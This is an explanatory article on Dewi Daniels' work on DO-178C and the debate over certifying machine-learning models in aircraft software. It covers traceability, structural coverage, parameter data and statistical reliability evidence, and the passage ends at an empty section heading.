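# Dewi Daniels, DO-178C and the Certification of Machine Learning in Aircraft

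## Who Dewi Daniels is and what DO-178C requires

Dewi Daniels is a British software safety consultant and the director of Software Safety Limited. Much of his published work concerns DO-178C, the guidance document that developers usually follow to get software for civil aircraft approved. He took part in the committee that wrote it.

RTCA, a standards body in the United States, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same guidance as ED-12C. Aviation authorities accept it as one way of showing that airborne software is fit for approval. The law doesn't require applicants to use it, but in practice few try another way. The committee that wrote it finished before neural networks became the usual tool for tasks such as recognising objects in a camera image. Engineers now want to use these networks in aircraft, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning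 Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists runway debris detection, collision avoidance and the recognition of spoken air traffic control messages among the possible uses. Nobody can generally explain the numbers inside a trained network the way a programmer can explain why each line of a conventional program is there. It is therefore unclear whether such a network can meet DO-178C's objectives, and what authorities could accept if it cannot.

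### Daniels and the DO-178C committee

Daniels wrote about DO-178C while it was still a draft. *Are we there yet?* (Daniels, 2011), presented in February 2011 at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Southampton, gave a practitioner's view of the standard. *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee* (Daniels, 2011) followed that September, when he worked for Verocel, a firm that verifies safety-critical software. It described how the committee organised itself and the voting rules its members used to settle the text. It also compared this process with the one behind Defence Standard 00-55, the British Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-related software. The two standards had very different histories, and Daniels thought the difference raised many questions about how best to develop safety standards, including the place of evidence in them.

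The voting rules matter for any later attempt to change the standard or depart from it. An objective is in DO-178C because a committee of practitioners agreed that it belonged there, which does not show that it reduces accident rates.

In *DO-178C – a Perspective*, presented at the symposium three years later, Daniels, Tudor and Hannan (2014) explained why the previous version, DO-178B, needed replacing. They described the publications that two committees, RTCA's SC-205 and EUROCAE's WG-71, produced over six years, and the Forum on Aeronautical Software, where discussion continued afterwards. The new publications included supplements that each adapt the objectives to one technique: DO-331 for model-based development, DO-332 for object-oriented programming and DO-333 for mathematical proof. None of the three deals with machine learning. A new standard can take years, as DO-178C did, and Dmitriev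 and colleagues give the slowness of consensus as a reason for working with the existing standards in the meantime.

Others in the field see Daniels as a source of advice. In February 2025 a member of the System Safety mailing list for safety engineers asked for a textbook on the strictest grade of airborne software. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, could not name one and suggested that Daniels might. Daniels (2025) recommended Leanna Rierson's *Developing Safety-Critical Software* as the best book on DO-178C he had read. He added that Rierson had been the US Federal Aviation Administration's chief adviser on airborne software and had also served on the committee.

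### Levels and objectives

An *objective* is something DO-178C requires a developer to show about the software or its development, for instance that the code traces to requirements. The developer has considerable freedom in how to meet each objective. A team may plan everything in advance or work in short cycles, as long as it maintains recorded links in both directions between requirements, code and tests.

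The number of objectives depends on the *software level*. Engineers determine the level in a safety assessment of the aircraft system, based on the worst plausible consequence of the software failing. Annex A of DO-178C lists the objectives that apply at each level.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
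| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An independent check means that somebody other than the author of an item verifies it.

The steps between levels are uneven. Level B has only two fewer objectives than Level A. One of those dropped requires the most demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code, and the other concerns machine code that the compiler adds and that can't be traced to the source code. Level C drops seven more, mostly about whether the requirements, design and code are verifiable and suit the computer that will run the program. Level D drops another 36. So for anyone who wants to fly a trained model, the safety assessment of its function may matter more than any property of the model.

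DO-178C does not explain why meeting all these objectives justifies confidence in the software. The FAA, the American regulator, published a report that reconstructs the missing reasoning as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety. It starts with Level D and adds what Levels C, B and A contribute. According to the report, the argument ultimately relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements given to the software team, both of which come from outside the software process. If those requirements are wrong, a team can meet every objective and still deliver software that does the wrong thing.

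### From requirement to tested code

For a low-fuel warning, for example, the *system requirement* might be that the crew get a warning whenever the usable fuel in a tank falls below 200 kilograms. The software team develops this into a *high-level requirement*, which states what the software must do. In this case, it must switch on the warning within one second after three successive readings below 200 kilograms. A *low-level requirement* is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it directly. It might be to store the last three readings, compare each with a constant, and set a flag if all three are lower. The programmer writes the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable program that the team loads onto the aircraft's computer.

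Sometimes the team needs a requirement that doesn't come from any higher-level requirement. Suppose the fuel sensor gives meaningless readings for two seconds after power-up, so the team decides that the software should ignore it for that long. In DO-178C, this is called a *derived requirement*. The team must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because they may see a danger that the programmers do not.

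Reviewers check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate and consistent, and they check the low-level requirements and the code in the same way. Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use ordinary readings above and below 200 kilograms. Others test *robustness* by using inputs that should never occur, such as a negative quantity of fuel. *Traceability* is the record that links the requirements, code and tests. An inspector can use it to find the requirement that justifies a line of code or the tests for a requirement.

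When the tests have run, engineers measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that they exercised. A branch that no test reached may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for. (For a neural network this measure is much less informative, since one arbitrary input can be enough to run all of the code.)

### What Level D leaves out

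Dmitriev and colleagues mark which development and verification objectives apply at Level D. The summary below combines their tables with the totals above.

| Group of objectives | Level A | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 7 | 4 |
| Checking the high-level requirements | 7 | 3 |
| Testing the executable program | 5 | 3 |
| Checking the design, the code and the verification results | 31 | 3 |
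| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority | 21 | 13 |
| Total | 71 | 26 |

Most of the objectives dropped at Level D come from the middle of the chain. If the low-fuel warning were Level D software, its developer would still have to write the high-level requirement and trace it to the system requirement. The developer would also have to report derived high-level requirements, define the software's architecture, and test the finished program on its intended computer with both normal and abnormal readings. But Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or for tests against them. A programmer still writes source code, but developing it, reviewing it, and measuring structural coverage are no longer objectives.

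Of the 31 objectives on checking the design, the code and the verification results, three remain. The developer must still show that the tests cover every high-level requirement, that any separate file of settings the program reads is correct and complete, and that the barriers between software of different levels hold. Some checks on the high-level requirements are also dropped, including whether they are verifiable and the algorithms are accurate.

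Half of what remains at Level D is planning and administration: identifying each version of each item, controlling changes, keeping archives and dealing with the authority. Dmitriev and colleagues see little in this that depends on the technology, and they expect developers of machine learning systems to manage it at any level. The other half is technical and depends almost entirely on testing the finished program's behavior against its high-level requirements. Testers can do this without understanding how the program works internally, which is why Dmitriev and colleagues aimed their proposal at Level D.

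### How developers train a network and freeze it

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*), and passes the result to the next layer. *W* and *b* hold adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, and *f* is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. In *supervised learning*, the most common method, developers collect examples with known answers, such as pictures of runways with and without debris. A training algorithm computes the network's average error *L* over these examples and shifts all the weights *w* slightly in the direction that reduces *L*, replacing *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L*(*w*) is the slope of the error and *η* is a small step size. It repeats this many times.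 The developers then try the network on test pictures that were not used in training, and when the results satisfy them, they freeze the weights. The network is then a fixed function, and the *trained model* that flies is the one they tested. Dmitriev and colleagues restrict their analysis to networks of this kind, and a 2024 NASA report on evidence for machine learning in aircraft systems also concentrates on them. Networks that keep learning in flight also exist, but they add further difficulty.

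### What Daniels has put on record about AI

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British association that runs the symposium and publishes a newsletter. Its publications list has seventeen pieces by Daniels, alone or with others, published between the end of 2012 and May 2026, one of which has "AI" in its title. The seventeen include *Certification in Civil Aviation* (2012), *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (2020) and, most recently, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026).

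Daniels' *Seminar Report - Developing Safe AI Systems* (2024) covers a seminar that the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) held in London on 27 June 2024. The seminar dealt with methods and tools for building safe AI systems, with testing, and with the quality and safety processes around them. The SCSC's announcement, *Developing Safe AI Systems* (2024), lists Richard Hawkins of the University of York and Gary Brown of Airbus among the speakers. Brown's subject was how AI and machine learning might fit into Part 21, the rules under which European authorities certify aircraft and approve the organisations that design them. The report's abstract credits the speakers with "possible ideas and approaches" and contains no verdict from Daniels, so the proposals should be attributed to the speakers rather than to him. Brown published his own paper, *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft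 Platforms*, in February 2025.

Two years earlier, Daniels had also given the highlights of a seminar, in *The Future of Coding for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022). The seminar was about software in general and covered programming languages, coding standards and ways of verifying code during its development. His other publications include *From the IBM 29 Card Punch to the Boeing 787 Dreamliner (and Beyond)*, a 2017 symposium paper, and *Letters to the Editor*, in the May 2024 newsletter. He also co-wrote two papers on related topics in 2022, one with Tudor on the misuse of statistics in software reliability and one with four co-authors on whether assured autonomy could change the outcome of accidents.

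Judging by the titles and abstracts of his work, Daniels has not published a direct argument about whether a trained model can meet DO-178C. His general views on software don't show what he thinks on this question, because someone who respects DO-178C could believe either that machine learning must satisfy it or that machine learning needs something else.

In a July 2025 message to the System Safety mailing list, which Ellims (2025) reproduced in his reply, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin wrote that nobody he knew on the revision of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics and software, saw any way for a deep neural network to fulfil its software requirements. Many of them were instead drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to enclose such networks inside critical systems. Ladkin also considered whether ordinary program code written by a language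 model could satisfy the standards. His quick answer was "no" for IEC 61508, which has more than fifty documentation requirements, and, with the necessary changes, for DO-178C. However, a reviewer can still read such code and trace it to a requirement, which is not possible with a file of trained weights.

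## Requirements, traceability and structural coverage

A trained model arguably does not fit DO-178C because it breaks the chain that links requirements, code and tests in an ordinary program. Its code is a short, general routine for multiplying and adding, and almost all of its behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote from a requirement. If this argument is right, a developer cannot meet the traceability objectives for the model, and could meet the coverage objectives while learning little about the model.

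### What requirements guarantee in ordinary software

Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain that once every requirements-based test has passed and structural coverage shows that all the code has run, engineers have some confidence that the requirements describe both what the software does and what it does not do. They add that the code may still contain errors, and that a gap in the requirements may go unnoticed.

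A requirement can also be wrong, and Daniels has written about this problem in conventional software. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) analyses why two new aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, one from Jakarta in October 2018 and one from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

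Daniels summed up the paper's two main points in a July 2020 message to the System Safety mailing list. According to Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, Boeing assessed MCAS as Level C because each activation could move the stabiliser only slightly, by 0.6 degrees in the original design and 2.5 degrees later. Boeing did not realise that, after a sensor failure, repeated activations could move the stabiliser to full nose-down. Daniels also understood that Boeing had checked the requirement only by applying 2.5 degrees in a simulator and confirming that a pilot could counteract it, apparently without simulating a failed sensor. As Daniels (2020) noted in another message that day, Boeing had also dropped high G-force as a condition for activation, so a single sensor could trigger MCAS.

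Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, gave a slightly different account of the simulator work. In their version, Boeing tested a limit of 0.6 degrees in the simulator and did no further hazard testing there after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds.

In Daniels' view, more software testing would not have found the fault, because the software met its requirements. He wrote that no passenger aircraft had been lost because software implemented its requirements incorrectly, but that several fatal accidents had happened when software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. His examples were the 737 MAX and an Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. A reply in *Correctness by Construction* accepted the claim but named three flights that luck and piloting skill had saved: a Malaysian Boeing 777 in 2005 and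 two Qantas A330s in 2008. The absence of losses is therefore weaker evidence of the code's quality than it first seems. Daniels concluded that the industry needs to improve at writing requirements and at validating them, which means checking that they specify the right behaviour. He thought that formal methods, which use mathematical proof, could help with this and with checking the code.

Perfect traceability would not have made MCAS safe, but written requirements gave engineers something specific to correct. Hampton and Daniels list the changes that regulators demanded before the aircraft could fly again, including two rules that a programmer can implement and a tester can check. MCAS must now compare the readings from both sensors and switch itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it may activate only once each time the angle gets too steep.

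### Weights that nobody wrote from a requirement

The developer of a network that looks for runway debris can still write a high-level requirement, for instance that the network must find a certain share of objects above a certain size. The next level of requirements is harder to write. Ashmore and Banks accept that engineers may be able to break such a requirement into parts, but not into statements detailed enough to code from.

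Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the same difficulty in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write that the intended behaviour of a trained model emerges from training and not from explicit "shall" statements. People can't interpret the weights, which limits the direct links a developer can record between a requirement and its implementation.

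Dmitriev and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to treat the trained model itself as the low-level requirements, since its arithmetic is explicit enough for a programmer to write code from it directly. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, offers a precedent. The code then traces easily to the model, but the model still doesn't trace to the high-level requirements, because nobody can say which weights serve which function. For the same reason, nobody can show that the tests cover everything the model specifies. They accept that the proposal solves neither problem above Level D. It doesn't have to solve them at Level D, because there are no objectives for low-level requirements at that level.

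### Two neurons that pass the same tests

A single neuron shows why structural coverage reveals little about a network. Suppose the correct behaviour is P = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1), but training produces Q = max(0, 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1). A tester tries the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1).

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output of P | Output of Q | Did the tester try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
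| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 5 | No |

At (2, 1) the sum inside P is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the sum inside Q is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. At (0, 1) both sums are −2, which each neuron replaces with 0. The two tests therefore exercise both branches of the code, one for positive sums and one for all others. They also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure that applies only at Level A. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, and the only condition here is whether the sum is positive. P and Q both pass with 100% coverage, although their outputs differ by 2 at (2, 0).

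The tests miss the difference because *x*₂ equals 1 in both, so they can only check the sum of the weight on *x*₂ and the offset, which is −2 for both neurons. Any other pair that adds up to −2 would also pass. Full coverage shows that both branches ran, but it does not show that the numbers in them were right or that the tests would have detected wrong ones.

Coverage would also miss this mistake in an ordinary program, but there the low-level requirement would contain the formula. A reviewer could compare it with the code and notice a 3 where there should be a 1, and a tester who read the requirement would have a reason to vary *x*₂. For a trained neuron, no document states that this weight should be −1. The reviewer has nothing to compare it with and must rely on the test results, to which the coverage figure adds almost nothing.

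More tests would help. If the tester knows that the function is a single neuron of this kind, the inputs (2, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0) determine all three of its numbers. But real networks have far more weights, and the effect of each depends on neurons in other layers. The tester can't use coverage to decide how many more tests to run, because it reaches 100% almost immediately. The program typically uses the same few lines of code for every neuron, and one input usually produces positive sums in some neurons and negative sums in others. This is why Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test case can achieve full coverage.

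### Training data as detailed requirements

One reply is that a trained model's training data are its detailed requirements. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, trace high-level requirements to requirements on the data and on performance, and treat the data as the low-level requirements. This has some merit, because a labelled picture of a runway specifies exactly what the network should output for that picture, and a reviewer can check the label. If the system must work at night, the developer can trace that requirement to a set of night pictures.

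According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in its guidance that developers should document the whole path from raw data through training to the final model. If the model later malfunctions, engineers can use these records to look for the cause in the data or the training run.

But the neuron example also shows that training data can leave a model's behaviour unspecified. If the data consist of (2, 1) with the answer 2 and (0, 1) with the answer 0, then P and Q both satisfy these "requirements", and the data don't settle what should happen at (2, 0). The choice between P and Q depends on other things, such as the training algorithm and the initial random weights. A low-level requirement in DO-178C is supposed to leave a programmer with no such choice. Luettig and colleagues themselves say that a gap remains between the requirements and what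 the model does.

The gap matters less when the problem is small. Adding (2, 0) with the answer 3 to the data would rule out Q. When a function has only a few numerical inputs with known limits, developers may be able to test the whole range at fine intervals, and the data then come close to a complete specification. There are far too many possible camera images to do this. Records of the data are useful in both cases, but they show where a model came from, not why a particular weight has its value.

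### Weights as parameter data

DO-178C uses the term *parameter data item* for data that changes what a program does without changing its code. The program reads this data from a separate file, such as a configuration table. Developers could put a neural network's weights in such a file, certify the general routine that uses them as ordinary software, and treat the weights as data.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, worked this out in detail for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their total weight, so operators use a cautious estimate. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, trained the network to use 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, each taken at 25 moments. They assumed the function would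 be Level C, where the objectives on low-level requirements apply.

No simple formula connects these 350 numbers to the weight, so the team could not specify the correct output for a given input. Instead, they wrote statistical requirements and used them as the DO-178C high-level requirements. The average error had to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the estimates had to account for more than 80% of the variation in the true weights. On test data not used in training, the average error was 1.9% and the estimates accounted for 84.9% of the variation.

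Below that level, the team separated the algorithm from the weights. The low-level requirements describe how to carry out the calculation and list the values of the weights. A checksum, a short number computed from the weights file, shows whether the weights on the aircraft are the ones that training produced. The team also showed mathematically that the intermediate results stay within the range the computer can represent. Because the weights are separate, developers can retrain the model and replace the file without changing the records for the code.

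The code must also reproduce the trained model faithfully. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, showed how to allow for small differences. Suppose the average error must not exceed *R*, and the version on the aircraft never differs from the trained model by more than *ε* on the test data. If the trained model's average error is at most *R* − *ε*, the version on the aircraft meets the limit. For the helicopter, the team set *ε* to zero, which requires identical outputs. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format achieved this. The ninth used an instruction that combines multiplication and addition and therefore rounds differently.

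Dmitriev and colleagues had considered parameter data four years earlier and rejected it. DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of a parameter data file. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for a small table of settings but impossible for a large network that people can't understand.

The helicopter work does not fully answer this objection. Listing the weights as low-level requirements makes them easy to trace to the file, but only because the requirement is a copy of the file. The weights of Q would also pass the checksum test, just as those of P would, if training had produced them. Only the average error on the test data connects the weights to the intended function, and a low average can hide large errors on particular flights. So the approach depends on whether an authority accepts statistical evidence as verification of the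 file. But it does give a sound way to show that the aircraft runs the model that the developers tested.

### Coverage measures for neural networks

If ordinary coverage measures are too easy to satisfy, researchers could design harder ones. The system DeepXplore introduced *neuron coverage* in 2017, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the many variants that followed. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines neuron coverage as the proportion of neurons that the tests activate, and points out that people who use it implicitly assume that a higher figure means a better set of tests. In the example above, the single input (2, 1) activates both P and Q, so it gives each of them 100% neuron coverage.

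Later measures are based on groups of neurons in a layer, or on how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed four measures of the second kind, inspired by MC/DC. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a few inputs can satisfy a weak measure, while a very strong one may take an impractical amount of computation.

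Even deciding what counts as a coverage measure has proved hard. Engineers can report coverage as a percentage only if there is a finite list of things to cover. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examined NLC, which its designers had presented as the only measure to meet all eight of their requirements, and concluded that it is not a coverage measure. A related quantity, *surprise adequacy*, measures how far a network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data. It has no upper limit, so researchers had to choose bounds, which no requirement on the aircraft function determines. They then divided the range between the bounds into intervals and counted how many the tests reached.

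Ashmore and Banks explain why these measures cannot serve the purpose that coverage serves for ordinary software. Engineers have a complete set of requirements for such software and can break the software down into small units whose behaviour closely follows the structure of the code. A neural network lacks these properties, and the link between a neuron's activation and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood. Luettig and colleagues also judge neuron coverage ineffective, because covering neurons does not cover behaviour in the way that covering lines of code does. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a study of a network that reads runway signs, nevertheless lists neural network coverage among the methods that might help to close the gaps at Levels A to C.

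Ashmore and Banks see other uses for the measures. Developers could use them to decide whether to collect more training data, or to generate new examples that add something to the existing ones. They could compare the training and test data as the network processes them, and might find that the test pictures activate combinations of neurons that the training pictures never did. If two networks perform equally well, they could choose the one that the tests cover better. They could also monitor activations in flight for unusual patterns. These are reasonable engineering uses, and none requires full coverage to mean that the network is correct.

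Developers can also judge tests without looking inside the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that structural measures can take a lot of work when developers retrain a model repeatedly. They argue that testing gives more assurance when it combines structural measures with others that don't depend on how the network is built.

### If traceability to weights is irrelevant

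Dmitriev and colleagues treat traceability as an objective that a trained model can't meet. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace goes further in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), calling the traceability objectives "irrelevant". He argues that neither the weights and layers nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that an engineer could trace to a specific requirement. On this view, even a complete table linking weights to requirements would be useless. In a later paper with Bezzecchi and Fabre, Cofer is more cautious, saying only that uninterpretable weights limit the links that developers can record.

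Cofer's point is persuasive for individual weights, but traceability is also meant to help show that the software does nothing unintended. Cofer keeps that purpose and asks how developers can show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. In Cofer's view, structural coverage can't show this, and it can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient data either. Developers would instead have to examine how the model behaves between its training examples, when its inputs change slightly, and near the limits of its intended operating conditions.

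One of Cofer's examples is a neural network for collision avoidance. Cofer, Liu and Osipychev analysed it with Marabou, a program that can prove whether a network has a stated property. When another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, the network always turned away from it, as the engineers expected. But it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Without tracing any of the network's weights, the team had found the kind of unintended behaviour that structural coverage is supposed to help find in ordinary software.

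They could do so because they could state the desired behaviour in terms of a few numbers, such as distance and direction. Cofer considers networks that interpret images the hardest to verify, partly because they are large and partly because it is difficult to write requirements for them. Nobody can define runway debris in terms of pixels, for example. Cofer asks whether engineers could instead describe scenes and measure how completely the training data cover the possible ones.

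## Deterministic behaviour and statistical evidence

When nobody can write detailed requirements for a neural network, its developers mostly judge it by counting its errors on sample inputs. They then have to argue that it will perform about as well in flight. Engineers were disputing this kind of argument for ordinary software long before anyone wanted to use neural networks in aircraft, and Daniels is one of its critics.

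### Deterministic, predictable and explainable

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and internal state. A frozen network normally meets this definition, even if some of its outputs are wrong. For example, the neuron Q always outputs 5 for the input (2, 0), although the correct output is 3. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calls such behaviour systematic, because an input that produces a wrong output once will produce it every time.

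Deterministic behaviour is different from predictability on untested inputs. An engineer who has tested the low-fuel warning at 190 kilograms can be confident that it will also work at 150, because the code compares every reading with 200. A network that finds a piece of debris in one picture may miss it in slightly different light, and no line of code shows where the answer changes. As Pai explains, a network would generalise perfectly if it matched the true relation between inputs and outputs everywhere. Developers usually don't know that relation, so they can only estimate how often the network will be wrong on new inputs.

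A model is explainable if people can follow the reasons for its outputs. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) separates this from accuracy. He calls a model "accurate" if its answers agree with the real world and "traceable" if it can supply reasoning that justifies them. DO-178C uses "traceability" in a different sense. A network that reads medical scans could be accurate, judged against experts and later outcomes, without supplying any reasons. Conversely, engineers could explain what MCAS did, but it still pushed the nose down when it should not have.

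Determinism is useful because engineers can repeat a test and get the same result, or reproduce a failure after an incident. But it gives them no evidence about the inputs they did not test.

If a model keeps learning in service, its weights become part of its internal state. It may still be deterministic in the strict sense, but the same picture can get a different answer a week later, and the function that engineers tested is no longer the one in use. NASA has flown such a network. After a DC-10 lost all use of its control surfaces and crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989, NASA modified an MD-11 so that a network turned the pilot's ordinary commands into changes in engine thrust. According to Ladkin, the network had been trained beforehand and adapted further during flight.

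The experiment succeeded, but certification is harder. In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) described the prospects for networks in flight control as "maybe" if they are trained in advance and engineers can prove stability mathematically, and "no" if they keep learning. He reasoned that developers must show a risk of around 10⁻⁹ for control systems, which they cannot do for a network that changes.

### How many hours without a failure

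Figures like 10⁻⁹ come from the aircraft's safety assessment, which limits how often a failure may occur. The limit for a minor failure is typically 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers apply these limits to hardware, but the DO-178C committee deliberately kept failure rates out of the software standard and relied on a rigorous development process to find mistakes. For a trained model, much of the evidence from that process is missing or, like structural coverage, uninformative. Supporters of machine learning therefore turn to statistics, since developers can at least measure how often a model is right.

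Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour and each hour is independent. The probability of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* = ln 20, or about 3. If the rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of no failures would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | One system running continuously (95%) |
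|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make the last row practical. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. If all of them carried the same system and flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take 37 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. A test programme with a few hundred units could demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁵.

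All these figures assume that the test conditions represent operating conditions, so three hundred thousand hours of testing over dry runways in summer don't support any claim about operation in snow.

### Daniels and Tudor's objections

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Nick Tudor argue that calculations of this kind give engineers too much confidence in software. Tudor works for D-RisQ, a firm that develops tools for mathematical proof. Daniels and Tudor object to treating software as a *Bernoulli process*, a series of trials, like coin tosses, that each end in success or failure with the same probability of success. They accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but argue that the probability of success is not usually constant, and give five examples.

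The first is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Its chance of success depends on what it has stored from earlier runs, whereas the outcome of a coin toss doesn't depend on earlier tosses.

In the second example, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. The day before, the 3/*n* formula would have given an upper bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on its failure rate, although the failure was certain.

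Defects cluster, so a component with one known defect is more likely to have others. Programs can have hidden modes that a rare sequence of inputs switches on, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97. Running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

Daniels and Tudor add that even a valid model has severe practical limits. People must use the software in exactly the same way in testing and in service, and the result applies only to the tested version on the same hardware. After any change, the count of hours starts again unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier ones. They also say that the count must restart after a single failure, which is too strict. If nobody changes the software, one failure only raises the 95% bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, although repairing the fault does cast doubt on the earlier hours.

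They allow one exception: the assumption might hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

They recommend formal methods and better requirements instead, as Daniels had done after the 737 MAX accidents. Like him, they also cite the safety record of nearly thirty years of software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C. Their evidence for formal methods includes a 2018 trial at Warwick University on automotive software with 48 planted errors. Human reviewers and two tools all found the 48, but D-RisQ's tool was much faster and found a 49th that nobody had planted. The result is encouraging for proof tools, although the trial was small and one of the authors works for D-RisQ.

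### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin replied to them later that year in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022). He goes through their examples in order and argues that none meets the conditions for using the model. In his view, they have shown that people can misuse statistics, which is no reason to give up statistics.

The first condition is a clear definition of a *trial*. A trial needs a known starting state, an input that triggers it, and an outcome that counts as success or failure. Earlier trials must not affect later ones. Ladkin's example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a warning signal stays on for a set time. The device resets all its memory to zero after each shutdown command, so engineers can treat each demand as a separate trial. Resetting the memory would also remove the problem with the counter.

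He argues that the date is an input to the leap-year program, and that every date in the test comes before the dates on which people will rely on the program. The test therefore never covered the conditions of use, and nobody should have had much confidence in the result. He adds that hours of operation need a different model, usually a Poisson process, which underlies the 3/*n* formula above. Hidden modes cause no special difficulty if their triggers occur at random in normal use, because they then count as ordinary failures. He doesn't see what the clustering of defects has to do with the question.

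Ladkin considers a million trials of one copy of a program to be the same experiment, or nearly the same, as one trial of each of a million copies. This is right if the program resets before every trial. But it doesn't answer the objection about duration for a program that runs for months without restarting, because a counter may overflow only near the end of the run.

Ladkin is right that the examples break the rules of the model, but engineers can find those rules hard to follow. In one of his own examples, a ship's radar stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea. Its manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to depend on it for timing. A test that ignored GPS would have given a misleading failure rate, and the manufacturer would not have known. Ladkin accepts that this is a practical problem. In a February 2022 mailing-list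 message titled *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, he had also written that many statistical techniques have prerequisites that are difficult to assure in practice.

A second reply, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), came from Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who have worked on software reliability for decades. They agree that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. But many safety systems have easier targets. The main software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and engineers eventually demonstrated this by statistical testing.

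They also point out that citing thirty years of safe flying is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following DO-178C was the reason. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of their paper, since the safety record is their main evidence that the alternative works.

### Whether a trained model has a failure rate

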